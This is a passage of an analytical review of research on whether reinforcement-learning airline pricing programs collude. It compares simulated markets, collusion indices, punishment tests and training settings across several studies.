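Competing airlines in this game mostly follow Littlewood's rule, but each counts the customers its rival may turn away as part of its own demand. A single owner of both planes still gets the high fare when a business customer finds one plane full and books on the other, whereas a competing airline loses that fare to its rival. Competing airlines therefore hold back more seats for business customers than a single owner would.

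Netessine and Shumsky used data on 471,000 tickets in 1,500 US markets to choose realistic values for fares and demand, then solved the game for 648 combinations. Across the two planes, which had 300 or 400 seats in total, the single owner offered between 0 and 111 more low-fare seats than the two competitors did, and 9.3 more on average. The chance that every low-fare customer found a seat was 48% under single ownership and 43% under competition. For high-fare customers, it was 71% under single ownership and 76% under competition.

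Unlike a typical monopoly, airlines that coordinate when fares are fixed sell more discount tickets, and business travellers lose out because they find both planes full. Airlines that stopped competing could still raise average fares by closing cheap classes early, but only if some of the customers they shut out then bought a more expensive ticket, which never happens in the games studied by Gu and by Netessine and Shumsky.

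So random demand can separate the two benchmarks in principle, but in Gu's version it probably separates them very little. Both of an airline's actions keep the business class open, and it can sell more tickets than it has seats, so it never turns away a business customer. The overflow behind Netessine and Shumsky's result therefore cannot occur. The airlines affect each other mainly through leisure customers, who outnumber the seats left for them by about 30 on every route, so each airline is close to solving its own separate problem, although the rule that steers customers towards the emptier plane complicates this a little. Only a full calculation could settle how far apart the benchmarks are, but the gap may well be smaller than the 4% to 5% by which the programs fell short of perfect foresight.

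One of Gu's robustness checks comes closer to a real test of cooperation. In it, business customers buy an $80 ticket whenever either airline has one on sale, so an airline that keeps its cheap class open late in the booking period can take business customers from its rival. The table gives an airline's average revenue per arriving business customer, ignoring seat limits and leisure customers.

| | Rival closes its cheap class | Rival keeps it open |
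|---|---|---|
| Airline closes its cheap class | $120 | $0 |
| Airline keeps it open | $80 | $40 |

If both airlines close the class, each has an even chance of a $240 sale, worth $120 on average. An airline that opens the class alone wins every customer, but at $80, so closing is better as long as the rival closes too. If the rival stays open, staying open is better, and each airline earns $40 on average. Both outcomes are stable, but the airlines earn three times as much when they both close the class.

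The benchmark question is meaningful here because competing airlines could get stuck at $40. Gu reports that in the main market this change lowered revenue by about 5% in both the single-airline and two-airline cases. That suggests the two airlines mostly ended up closing their cheap classes together. But a shared network makes such coordination easy, since it tends to choose the same action for both. Two airlines with separate programs would each have to learn that the other would reliably close. And because an airline gains nothing by opening alone, the two need no threat of punishment to keep their cheap classes closed.

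### Two airlines using EMSR-b

Gu includes one comparison that might look like a competitive benchmark, a market in which both airlines used EMSR-b. Each airline knew how many customers would arrive on the route but not how many would choose its own flight. The cancellation rate was 5%.

| Expected customers (business / leisure) | EMSR-b, single airline | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Seats sold, two airlines |
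|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 90 | 97.0% | 89.4% | 89.0% | 82% |
| 60 / 70 | 96.9% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 92% |
| 20 / 110 | 97.0% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 92% |

The two EMSR-b airlines earned 2 to 8 percentage points less than a single airline using the same rule with an exact forecast. Their results also varied far more from flight to flight. Gu concludes that uncertainty about which airline customers will choose keeps EMSR-b airlines from reaching the collusive outcome, while deep Q-learning adapts and is more likely to sustain it.

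A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that the EMSR-b airlines held seats for customers who never came. In the main market, each 50-seat plane flew with about nine empty seats, although plenty of leisure customers wanted to travel. Nine more $80 tickets would have brought in about $720, or 10% of $7,200, which is nearly the whole shortfall. Undercutting can't explain it, because these airlines' fares were fixed too.

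Their revenue also cannot serve as the competitive benchmark, because either airline could have earned more by releasing more cheap seats. As with the single airline, the comparison mainly shows the value of learning from past flights. The result would be much the same if the learning program had been competing.

Both pairs of airlines, incidentally, split their revenue almost equally.

### Are a rival's bookings public?

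Gu argues that the result should worry regulators because the program needs little information. Its inputs are the number of bookings at each point in time and each airline's capacity, prices and open classes. Gu says these data are often available from industry databases, or an airline can infer them from competing on the same routes every day.

Airlines do publish their schedules, and anyone can look up which fares are on sale. But the program also reads the exact number of business and leisure tickets the rival has sold for an upcoming flight, which is not in any of the public databases Gu names.

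The first on Gu's list is DB1B, the US government's quarterly survey of 10% of airline tickets. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Airline Origin and Destination Survey (DB1C)* replaced it in July 2025, and covers 40% of tickets and appears monthly. The new survey gives fares, routes and passenger numbers, but only after people have flown. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Updates to the Origin-Destination Survey of Airline Passengers* (2023), the rule that created it, set an initial target of publishing each month's data 75 days after the month ends, so figures for March flights would arrive in mid-June.

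An airline also could not use the survey to reconstruct how a past flight filled up. The U.S. Department of Transportation decided not to collect the date of purchase or the date of the flight, because purchase dates could let airlines work out each other's booking curves. The survey records only the month of travel and whether the customer bought the ticket up to 21 days ahead, 22 to 90 days ahead, or more than 90 days ahead. Most of Gu's business customers book within the last 21 days, so the survey would put them in the same group.

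T-100, the next on the list, is the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' database *Air Carrier Statistics (Form 41 Traffic)- All Carriers*. It shows how many passengers each airline carried on each route and how many seats it flew, but contains no bookings. OAG's *User Guide* puts the delay in the data at three months for domestic flights and six for international ones. An airline could use these data to learn its rival's capacity and how full the rival's planes usually are. OAG, which Gu also names, is best known for flight schedules. PODS, the last on the list, is the Passenger Origin/Destination Simulator.

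That leaves MIDT, the booking data from the reservation systems used by travel agents. Travel Weekly's *Data tapes* describes records of how many bookings each agency made on each airline, with the flight and the type of fare. These records come much closer to what Gu's program needs. According to Business Travel News' *DOT Questions MIDT*, US rules at the time required the reservation systems to offer the data to participating airlines, and many travel agents objected to the sales. But airlines had to pay for the data, and agency records leave out the tickets that a rival sells directly to customers.

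An airline could still estimate its rival's bookings. If the rival withdraws its $80 fare three months before departure, it has probably sold a lot of cheap seats. A program might not need more than such clues. Gu could have tested this by hiding the rival's bookings or adding errors to them, but the experiment uses only exact counts.

Better information may not help airlines collude. In the paper that Managerial Econ summarises, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol find that sharing occupancy data makes competition more intense, because firms then compete based on actual conditions rather than average ones.

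Besides booking counts, Gu's airlines share a single network, which trains on both airlines' decisions and revenue and then chooses actions for both. Gu describes this as contributing to a common "knowledge pool" and gives historical databases and outsourcing companies as examples. Of the two, only an outsourcing company could also set fares for both airlines, so a shared pricing vendor is the closest real counterpart to Gu's controller.

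## What happens when each airline's program pursues only its own profit?

When each airline's program is trained only on that airline's profit, profits still end up slightly above the competitive level. Friedrich and colleagues found an average collusion index of 0.23 for pairs of deep Q-learning programs, which in their market means profits about 2.5% above the competitive level. For pairs using PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the pricing policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, the average was 0.43, or profits about 4.6% above that level. Researchers at Amadeus, which supplies revenue management software to airlines, tested a single deep Q-learning airline against a rival that followed a simple rule. The learning airline earned more than a conventional system had, but the two airlines' combined revenue fell.

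### A market where airlines can undercut each other

Friedrich and colleagues simulate one route on one day, with one flight per airline. The booking period has 20 rounds. In each round, the two airlines set their fares simultaneously, customers respond, and each airline earns its fare minus a cost of 1 on every ticket it sells. There are no fare classes, so each program decides only what to charge.

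Each round brings 1,000 possible customers, and each airline starts with 8,800 seats, or 440 per round. No plane is that large, but only the ratio of seats to customers matters, so one can picture 88-seat planes and 10 possible customers per round. Unlike in a real market, customers are the same in every round, with no late rush of business travellers, and nobody cancels. The same fares also always produce the same sales, because demand is not random.

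Customers choose according to a logit model, which economists often use to describe choices among a few options. Each option has an attractiveness that falls as its price rises, and its share of customers equals its share of the total attractiveness. Here an airline's attractiveness is

A = exp((2 − fare) ÷ 0.25)

where exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power that follows. The 2 stands for the quality of the flight, and the 0.25 determines how readily customers switch when fares differ. Staying at home has an attractiveness of 1, so the first airline's share is

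A₁ ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + 1)

Suppose both airlines charge 1.925. Each has an attractiveness of 1.35 and wins 36.5% of customers, which gives it 365 passengers and a profit of 365 × 0.925, or about 338. If one airline cuts its fare to 1.66, its attractiveness rises to 3.90, and it sells 624 tickets and earns 412. Its rival sells 216 tickets and earns 200. Gu's airlines could not undercut each other this way because their fares were fixed.

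If an airline sells out, it drops out of the formula, and the remaining customers choose between its rival and staying at home.

### How the programs learn

Before each round, each program receives both airlines' latest fares and unsold seats, along with the time left. It then picks one of 15 fares between 1.647 and 1.971. Each airline has its own small network, and the two share no weights. Each program's reward is its own airline's profit, which the other airline affects only by competing for the same customers.

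The deep Q-learning pairs trained on 50,000 simulated flights. They chose every fare at random at first, but only 1.5% of fares by the end. The replay buffer held 200,000 records, enough for 10,000 flights.

PPO's network instead assigns a probability to each fare, and the program draws its fare from those probabilities. After each flight, training raises the probability of fares that earned more than expected and lowers the probability of those that earned less, with a limit on how far the probabilities can move in one update. A small bonus for varied choices keeps the program from settling on a fare too early, and Friedrich and colleagues gradually reduced it almost to zero. The PPO pairs needed only 1,000 training flights.

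An airline with one daily departure would need 137 years to run 50,000 flights, but less than three to run 1,000. PPO therefore looks closer to something an airline could train on real sales. The comparison makes PPO look more practical than it is, though, because a real airline would have to learn from flights whose demand changes from day to day.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs with each method, starting each pair from different random values, then watched each trained pair sell one more flight.

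### Calculating the two benchmarks

In simpler pricing games, economists can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices with a formula. Seat limits rule that out here, so Friedrich and colleagues search for the prices numerically.

The joint-monopoly benchmark is the easier one to calculate. A computer search treats the two airlines as if they had a single owner and searches for the 20 fares for each airline that bring in the most combined profit without selling more seats than the planes have.

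For the competitive benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues treat the flight as a game in which each airline commits to all 20 of its fares before sales open. The computer starts with a guess at both airlines' lists of fares. It finds the most profitable list for the first airline while holding the second's fixed, then does the same for the second, and repeats both steps until neither list changes. At that point, neither airline can earn more by changing its own fares alone. Because the search can get stuck on a list that is better than similar lists but not the best overall, they run it from several starting points.

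Neither real airlines nor the programs commit to their fares in advance, but Friedrich and colleagues prove that the lists also form a Nash equilibrium when airlines can react to each other. If the rival will follow a fixed list whatever happens, an airline gains nothing by watching the rival, so its best list is as good as any more flexible policy. Some lists would attract more customers than the airline has seats for, but the airline could then earn at least as much by raising its fare in the round when it sells out until demand matched the seats left.

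The proof shows that this is one equilibrium of the game, but not that it is the only one. The usual arguments for uniqueness fail once seats are limited. Profit above the benchmark is therefore more than competing airlines would earn in this equilibrium, but they might still earn it in another.

Both benchmarks turn out to be constant fares, repeated in all 20 rounds. The competitive fare is 1.693, at which each airline sells 440 seats per round and fills its plane. The monopoly fare is 1.925, at which each sells 365 and leaves about a sixth of its seats empty. (At 1.693 the demand formula actually gives 436 customers, not 440, but this changes the percentages below by only a few tenths of a point.)

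Competitive profit per round is then 0.693 × 440, or about 305, and monopoly profit is 0.925 × 365, or about 338, which is less than 11% higher. The gap is small because limited seats already keep competitive fares high. An airline that is going to sell out has no reason to cut its fare further. With unlimited seats, competing airlines would charge 1.471 and earn about 222 per round, so monopoly profit would be 52% higher.

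### An index that penalises lopsided outcomes

Friedrich and colleagues first calculate the basic collusion index for each airline separately. They then combine the two numbers in a way that gives less credit when one airline gets most of the gain:

index = ((√gain₁ + √gain₂) ÷ 2)²

If an airline earns less than the competitive profit, its gain is negative. The calculation then takes the square root of the gain's absolute value and makes the result negative.

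Three outcomes with the same average gain of 0.1 can have different index values. The index is 0.1 if both airlines gain 0.1, 0.05 if one gains 0.2 and the other nothing, and about 0.01 if one gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.1. All three would count as equally collusive under a plain average, although in the last case one airline would have done better under competition.

Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of average is subjective. The choice matters when comparing studies, because the same profits can produce a lower index here than in the 2020 experiment, which used a plain average. An index of 0.23 here therefore corresponds to a plain average gain of at least 0.23.

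### Why high fares should unravel

In theory, having a last day of sale is enough to prevent collusion on a flight's price. The argument, called backward induction, starts on the last day and works back to the first.

If both airlines have charged 1.925 for 19 rounds, each has sold 6,935 seats and has 1,865 left, more than there are customers in the final round. If its rival stays at 1.925 in that round, an airline earns 338 by doing the same and 412 by cutting to 1.66. The rival would have no later round in which to retaliate, so both airlines should cut.

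In round 19, both airlines know that they will compete in round 20 whatever they do now. Neither can deter a price cut by threatening a price war in round 20, so both should cut prices in round 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 18 and every earlier round, so two perfectly rational airlines would compete from the day bookings open.

The argument is exact when seats are unlimited. When seats are limited, the argument is harder to make because the rounds are no longer separate: a seat sold today cannot be sold tomorrow. But an earlier model, from *A game theoretic model for airline revenue management and competitive pricing* (2008), reaches a similar conclusion for two airlines with limited seats. Each airline sells one flight and attaches no conditions to its fares. If the airlines can choose any fare, the game has only one equilibrium in which neither airline chooses at random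 and each airline's policy remains its best response from every point in the booking period onwards. When the planes are large, fares in that equilibrium spiral down to the lowest level, and revenue is far below what the airlines would earn by cooperating.

The 2008 paper also notes that a repeated game would better describe two airlines that share a route, because they compete again on each day's flight. An airline that undercuts on Monday's flight can face retaliation on Tuesday's, and there is no final flight from which to start the backward reasoning.

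The programs in Friedrich and colleagues' study cannot use that kind of threat directly, because each flight starts afresh and a program does not see what its rival charged on the last one. Earlier flights affect a program only through training, which slowly changes its network. If one program starts to undercut, the other may gradually learn to charge less on later flights.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why the programs can end up above the competitive level. Backward induction requires a long chain of reasoning, but the programs have to find each step by trial and error. A program must first discover that cutting its fare in round 20 raises its profit. Cutting in round 19 becomes clearly worthwhile only after its rival has also learned to cut in round 20. The two then have to repeat the process for each earlier round, while experimenting less and less.

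### Fares fall, then rise together

Fares followed the same path in training under both methods, first falling to about the competitive level. Early on, each program faced a rival that priced almost at random. It could not influence that rival's next fare, so it learned to take as much profit as it could in each round. As random choices became rarer, each program's rival became more predictable. The two programs then gradually raised their fares together until fares levelled off.

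This order of events counts against one common explanation for high prices in such experiments, that the programs happen to start with high prices and stop exploring before they learn that undercutting is profitable. These programs learned to undercut and then moved away from it, though they could still have missed more complicated ways of undercutting.

The table converts the average index over the last tenth of training into profit per round, assuming that both airlines gained equally.

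| | Collusion index | Profit per airline per round | Compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0 | 305 | – |
| Deep Q-learning pairs | 0.23 | 312 | +2.5% |
| PPO pairs | 0.43 | 319 | +4.6% |
| Joint-monopoly benchmark | 1 | 338 | +10.7% |

If one unit of price is $100 and the planes are scaled down to 88 seats, the cost per passenger is $100, the competitive fare is about $169, and the monopoly fare is about $193. An airline earns about $6,100 per flight under competition and $6,750 under joint monopoly. Deep Q-learning adds about $150 per flight to the competitive profit, and PPO adds about $280. If each pair of programs charged one constant fare throughout, these gains would correspond to fares roughly 2% above the competitive level with deep Q-learning and 4% above it with PPO.

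Those sums are small for a single flight, though not for an industry with thin profit margins. They are also well below the monopoly split that Gu reported, and below the index of 0.70 to 0.90 that Calvano and colleagues found in a market with no end date.

One possible objection is that the lowest available fare, 1.647, was well above the 1.471 that airlines with plenty of seats would charge in open competition. This floor rules out the harshest price wars early in the booking period, when no airline is short of seats. Friedrich and colleagues therefore repeated the deep Q-learning experiment with fares as low as about 1.471. The programs soon stopped using the added low fares, and the same fall and rise followed.

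### What happens during a flight

The trained deep Q-learning programs started with fairly low fares and raised them over the first part of the booking period. Both programs cut their fares again near departure.

The first steps of backward induction predict the late price cut. The programs had learned to cut prices when a rival has no time left to respond, but the cuts did not spread back to the opening rounds. The index levelled off and then changed little even when Friedrich and colleagues extended the training, so the unravelling seems to stop after its first few steps.

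(Late customers in this market are no different from early ones, so the fall comes from competition alone.)

Friedrich and colleagues interpret the early rise as signalling, in which each airline raises its fare a little and goes further if the other follows. The rise shows that the programs respond to each other within a flight. But each program also observes the time left, so it could have learned just that its rival tends to charge more in round 8 than in round 2.

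The PPO programs did almost the opposite, opening with high fares and gradually undercutting each other, though their fares were still collusive at departure. They seem to have learned over many flights to start high, without first having to establish cooperation on each flight. They also never learned the profitable late cut, or at least did not use it much, which helps explain their higher index.

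Gu's program could read its rival's exact bookings. Friedrich and colleagues tested how much this kind of information matters by hiding the rival's unsold seats. The index fell by only 0.02 with either method, to 0.41 for PPO and 0.21 for deep Q-learning. In this market, programs can therefore keep fares above the competitive level using little more than public fares. However, with identical planes and steady demand, an airline can guess its rival's unsold seats fairly well from its own.

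In another test, the time left before departure was hidden from the programs. If a known last day were the main obstacle to collusion, this should have helped them collude. Instead, the index fell a little, to 0.36 for PPO and 0.19 for deep Q-learning. The programs could still estimate the time left from the number of unsold seats, so the test is not clean, but it gives no sign that knowing the departure date holds the index down.

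### Do the programs punish a price cut?

Friedrich and colleagues used the forced-cut test from the 2020 experiment to find out what keeps fares up. They made one trained deep Q-learning program cut its fare in a single round, either the first or the ninth, and then let both programs continue as usual.

The rival cut its own fare only slightly, and the deviating program soon returned to nearly its earlier fare. Over the whole flight, the deviating airline broke even, and its rival lost about 0.2% of its profit.

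In the 2020 experiment, a forced price cut typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, but here it cost nothing. An airline that breaks even by cutting its price has no reason to cut but no strong reason not to, and a slightly better-timed cut could well be profitable.

Friedrich and colleagues also mapped how the deep Q-learning programs respond in general. For every combination of the two latest fares, they recorded which fare the program would choose next, at several points in the booking period, and averaged the results over the 100 pairs. (They call these maps best-response surfaces, but each shows the fare that the program itself values most, which may not be the most profitable one.)

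When a rival cut its fare, the programs always lowered theirs. After a cut of their own, they went lower still near the start and end of the booking period, as would make sense if a price war were coming. In the middle of the period, they returned to their earlier fare or went above it. If both airlines started near the competitive fare, these responses would raise their fares to about 1.81, halfway to the monopoly fare.

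If both airlines held a fare of 1.81 for the whole flight, the index would be about 0.7. The average was only 0.23, so most pairs spent much of the flight at lower fares or at fares that did not match.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the programs have learned how to compete and sustain high fares through rewards and punishments. In the last fifth of training, the two programs together still made about one random choice per flight, by a rough calculation from the exploration schedule. Each had therefore been trained on thousands of isolated price changes, which supports the conclusion because its responses to them were probably learned and not accidental.

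But a lower fare after a rival's cut is not necessarily a punishment. Suppose an airline has plenty of seats and wants only to earn as much as possible in the current round. By the demand formula, it should charge about 1.66 if it expects its rival to charge 1.925, and about 1.57 if it expects 1.693. So an airline with no interest in collusion would also lower its fare if it took a rival's cut as a sign of more to come. Identifying a punishment would require showing that the responding airline cuts its fare by more than its own short-term profit justifies, and Friedrich and colleagues do not make that comparison.

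The PPO results also fit poorly with Friedrich and colleagues' view that punishment sustains high fares, because one would then expect more punishment where fares are higher. PPO reached almost twice the index of deep Q-learning, yet they report that it does not seem to punish strongly. It tended to reset its fare after a rival's cut and to undercut when the rival charged more. They describe this as a slow price war on which both programs have come to rely.

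The airlines may have little to gain by undercutting each other, and so less to punish than the word "collusion" suggests. Suppose both charge 1.73, which gives an index close to that of the deep Q-learning pairs. Each sells about 427 seats per round out of an average of 440. If one undercut the other for the whole flight and its rival never reacted, it could sell only 13 more seats per round, raising its profit by at most about 1%. At the monopoly fare, where planes leave with many empty seats, the same calculation gives 10%.

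At the fares these programs reached, seat limits remove most of the gain from undercutting, so a weak punishment might be enough to deter it. The small gain also makes the forced-cut test hard to interpret. A single round at 1.693 against a rival charging 1.73 would bring in less than 0.2% of the flight's profit, so even an unpunished deviation would look almost like breaking even. A search for the most profitable deviation over any number of rounds, like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran for the 2020 market, would be more informative.

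### The Amadeus experiment

Several years earlier, researchers at Amadeus had put an airline run by a deep Q-learning program into a competitive market. They wanted to know whether such a program could replace a conventional revenue management system, and were not studying collusion. Acuna Agost and Fiig (2017) presented the first results in *The end of Airline Revenue Management as we know it?*, and the team described its system more fully in *Reinforcement learning applied to airline revenue management*.

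The two-airline simulation had 50 seats, 10 fare classes and 20 decision points. At each point the program chose the lowest fare to offer, or stopped selling. The fare classes had no conditions, so a business traveller could buy the cheapest ticket on sale. This made competition much fiercer than in Gu's main market, where business customers never bought an $80 ticket.

The program's state consisted of the time left and its own bookings, and did not include the rival's fares. It could therefore respond to a rival's price cut only through the effect on its own sales, which rules out the kind of retaliation Calvano and colleagues described.

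Acuna Agost and Fiig first ran a conventional system against a simple rule, AT80. The conventional system forecast demand and calculated the best fare for each situation as if the airline had no rivals. To make it a strong benchmark for the learning program, they adjusted its estimate of what customers would pay until it earned as much as possible. They then replaced it with deep Q-learning and kept AT80 as the rival.

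| First airline's system | First airline's revenue | Revenue of the AT80 rival |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 89 |
| Deep Q-learning | 102.5 | 80 |

The learning program earned 2.5% more than the system it replaced, entirely at the expense of its rival, which lost about 10%. The two airlines' combined revenue fell by more than 3%.

The booking patterns show that the program closed its cheap classes early, so customers looking for low fares went to the rival and filled its plane. Near departure, when the rival had few seats left, the program opened more classes and sold to the late customers. This is intelligent pricing and, in a sense, the reverse of collusion, because the program profits from its rival's shortage of seats.

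However, only one of the two airlines was learning, and its strategy works only if the rival accepts the low-fare customers it leaves. If both airlines used such a program and held back seats early, both would approach departure with many empty seats and have to compete for the same late customers. Since any customer could buy the cheapest ticket on sale, each airline would have a strong reason to open a lower fare class than the other. If one instead started selling cheaply earlier, the other would lose bookings and have reason to do the same.

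The 2008 game-theory paper found the same kind of downward pressure on fares in a very similar market, also with one flight per airline and no conditions on fares. It simulated two airlines that estimated customers' sensitivity to price from their own bookings and then priced as if they were monopolists. When the planes were large, fares spiralled down in the simulation, as they did in the equilibrium. Such an airline cannot tell whether a lost customer found a better offer elsewhere or was unwilling to pay, so every cut by a rival makes its own fares look too high. The paper concluded that airlines could not fully automate dynamic pricing and that analysts would have to supply the long-term strategy.

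Fare cuts that lower airlines' revenue can also hurt some passengers. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Flying into uncharted territory* describes an economic model in which two airlines respond to each other's fares as well as to demand. They can cut fares so far that each sells too many seats too early. The airlines then lose late customers who would have paid more, and some people who need to travel the next day find no seat. When one carrier stopped considering its competitor's prices but monitored its rivals in other ways, its revenue rose and consumers were better off too.

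The Amadeus result cannot be placed on the collusion index, because the team compared the program's revenue with that of a conventional system, not with the competitive and joint-monopoly benchmarks. The conventional system and its AT80 rival could already have been earning more than the competitive level. In the table's units, the two airlines together earned 189 before the program was introduced and 182.5 afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that two competing airlines would earn 170 together and a joint monopoly 210. The index after the fall would then still be positive, at about 0.3. If competing airlines would instead earn 185, the index would be negative.

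## Why do the studies disagree, and is what they find collusion?

The airline simulations disagree mainly because the researchers built different markets and trained their programs differently. Gu gave one program control of both airlines and fixed their fares, so even competing airlines would probably have earned about as much as a monopolist. Friedrich and colleagues let two separate programs undercut each other. In the Amadeus experiment, only one of the two airlines used a program that was learning. Even programs trained in the same market can reach very different prices, because settings that engineers choose for speed or stability affect how far prices rise. Economists also dispute whether the higher prices amount to collusion, which depends on why the programs don't undercut each other.

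### Scarce seats leave little to collude over

The fewer seats airlines have, the closer competitive fares come to the monopoly fare. In the market that Friedrich and colleagues simulated, the two are equal when each airline has only 365 seats per round, the number it would sell at the monopoly fare, so the airlines would gain nothing from collusion.

The table shows how fast the gain shrinks. The rows for 400 and 380 seats follow from the demand formula in the previous section.

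| Seats per airline per round | Competitive fare | Competitive profit per round | Extra profit under joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than about 470 | 1.47 | 222 | 52% |
| 440 (main experiment) | 1.69 | 305 | 11% |
| 400 | 1.83 | 331 | 2% |
| 380 | 1.89 | 336 | less than 1% |
| 365 | 1.925 | 338 | none |

An index of 0.5 means 26% more profit when seats are plentiful but only 1% more when each airline has 400 seats per round.

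The index itself also fell when Friedrich and colleagues reduced the number of seats. They attribute this to a coordination problem. Each airline earns most when it is somewhat cheaper than its rival, so the two can reach high fares only by raising them together, step by step. The 15 available fares always span the gap between the two benchmarks, so when that gap narrows, the steps get smaller and an airline's most profitable fare lies more steps below its rival's. The result may therefore depend partly on how the researchers chose the available fares.

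The deep Q-learning programs colluded more when there was no seat limit. Their index was still rising when training ended, and they charged high fares from the first round of each flight. They also reacted more strongly when the researchers forced one of them to cut its fare.

Giving the airlines planes of different sizes barely changed the index. The PPO pairs reached 0.44 when one airline had 440 seats per round and the other 400, compared with 0.43 when the planes were equal. The airline with fewer seats charged more. If these results carry over to real routes, collusion would cost passengers most on flights that would otherwise leave with many empty seats.

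### Longer selling periods

The index rose with both methods when Friedrich and colleagues added rounds before departure. They had expected this, because a longer selling period gives an airline more time to retaliate against a price cut.

A simpler possibility is that the deep Q-learning programs' late fare cuts always take up the last few rounds, which are a smaller share of flights with more rounds. The average index would then rise on those flights even if the programs didn't retaliate more.

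Real airlines sell a flight for up to a year and can change its fares daily, so simulations with 20 rounds may understate the risk. But pricing is also harder to learn over more rounds. As the number of rounds grew, the two deep Q-learning programs ended up with fares further apart, whereas PPO still performed well.

### Technical settings that change the outcome

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the training settings one at a time, with 40 pairs of programs for each value. A low learning rate, which makes a program change little after each experience, led to more competitive fares. The programs still learned to compete early in training, but they raised fares together less often, and these joint increases were more likely to collapse. A higher learning rate did not reliably produce more collusion, because the programs could then overreact to a rival's random fares.

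A larger replay store raised the index for deep Q-learning. In a large store, a rival's single price cut is one record among many, so a program is unlikely to train on it soon. Training less often had a similar effect, up to a point. If Friedrich and colleagues are right about the cause, fares stay high because the programs are slow to learn from each other's price cuts, and retaliation has little to do with it.

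PPO programs trained several times on each batch of flights, and more passes produced more collusion. Running many simulated flights in parallel reduced collusion, and fares quickly fell to roughly the competitive level and stayed there. PPO draws its fares at random, so each copy of a flight unfolds differently. A program that trains on many copies at once probably cannot identify its rival's underlying strategy, and learns only what is profitable against its rival's average behaviour.

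Engineers often run simulations in parallel to save time, so a firm could prevent collusion without intending to. Friedrich and colleagues expect the same effect in deep Q-learning if flights simulated in parallel fill the program's replay buffer, but they show it only for PPO.

### One market, several answers

Several teams have trained deep Q-learning programs outside aviation, in the market from the 2020 experiment. Plain Q-learning had reached an index of 0.85 in that market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

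Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, tested whether prices depend on which past experiences the programs learn from. When two deep Q-learning programs trained on random samples from their last 2,000 rounds, they mostly charged 1.47 or 1.51. Their average price was about 1.50, only 6% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Each program's preferred price was the same whatever its rival had charged, so neither could punish a price cut.

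Han then had the programs train only on their latest 128 rounds, and prices rose slightly. Han attributes this to the rival behaving fairly consistently over a short period, which makes it easier to coordinate with. A random sample mixes records from different stages of the rival's learning.

In a third version, each program stored only the rounds in which it earned no more than its rival. Han chose this rule because many firms judge their managers against competitors. Both programs settled at 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price, and again neither punished a forced price cut. The demand formula implies that either could have earned about 10% more in every round by charging 1.59. They never learned this because the rule discarded the rounds in which undercutting succeeded.

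Han's first result seems to conflict with the airline experiment, in which fares rose above the competitive level even though Friedrich and colleagues also used random replay. The size of the replay store may explain part of the difference. Both experiments trained deep Q-learning for a million rounds, but Han's store held the most recent 0.2% of them, compared with 20% in the airline experiment.

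Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found low prices. Their deep Q-learning pairs reached an index of about 0.1 and their PPO pairs about 0, compared with 0.6 for plain Q-learning. They argue that plain Q-learning settles on high prices because it learns from each round as it happens, before the rival's behaviour has changed much.

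Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*. Their Double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning designed to avoid overestimating the value of actions, reached a higher index than plain Q-learning.

| | Training rounds, deep Q-learning | Index, deep Q-learning | Index, plain Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, random replay | 1,000,000 | 0.06 (from prices) | – |
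| Deng and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sravon and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The short training may explain the high figure in the last row. Sravon and colleagues gave each program a replay store of 50,000 records, five times the length of the run, so at the end the programs were still training on their early random prices. They also tested particle swarm optimisation, which searches for the best price against the rival's current one and cannot threaten the rival. It still reached an index of 0.33, which is another reason to be cautious about the high figure.

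More training does not always bring prices down, though. In the airline experiment, it eventually raised them.

The ranking of the two methods also differs between studies. PPO was the more collusive method in the airline market but the more competitive one in Deng and colleagues' study. Deng and colleagues attribute its low prices to its cautious updates and continued exploration. Friedrich and colleagues reduced PPO's exploration almost to zero and had it make 20 passes over each batch, a setting that raised prices in their own tests. Prices are therefore hard to predict from the choice of method alone.

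The choice of market matters even within a single study. Where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, the deep Q-learning pairs of Deng and colleagues reached an index of about 0.3 instead of 0.1. Both deep methods also reached about 0.3 in a market with limited capacity. In that market, however, the more expensive seller gets no customers even when the cheaper one cannot serve them all. On a real route, travellers who found the cheaper flight full would try the other airline, so the result is weak evidence of how the programs would price scarce seats.

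*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest profits. With three or five sellers using either deep Q-learning or PPO, its profit indices were consistently above 0.7 and sometimes above 1. Hiding sellers' prices from their rivals made little difference, because a seller can partly infer its rivals' prices from its own profit.

An index above 1 should be impossible if the monopoly benchmark is right, but it occurs here because of how the simulated customers behave. In one example, one seller charged 1.01, barely above its cost of 1, and two charged 1.75. The reported profits imply total sales of about 99 units, as many as if everyone had paid 1.01, even though a third of the buyers paid 1.75. The cheap seller brought customers into the market, and the expensive sellers profited from them. Real travellers attracted by a $100 fare would rarely buy a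 $175 ticket for a similar flight, so these results are a poor guide to airlines. Schlechtinger and colleagues also did not test what happens when one seller is forced to cut its price.

### Random demand

Real bookings fluctuate from day to day. Sravon and colleagues tested the effect of such fluctuations by adding random demand shocks that the programs could not observe. Some shocks faded quickly and others lasted many rounds.

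In the market from the 2020 experiment, large and lasting shocks lowered the index for Double DQN from 0.42 to −2.81. The index fell because the competitive benchmark rose from 1.47 to 1.91, not because collusion collapsed. The benchmark rose because random swings in a product's appeal raise demand on average in this market. The programs failed to raise their prices to match, and their average price hardly changed, from 1.66 to 1.67. As a result, customers went from being 24% worse off than under competitive prices without shocks to 58% better off with them.

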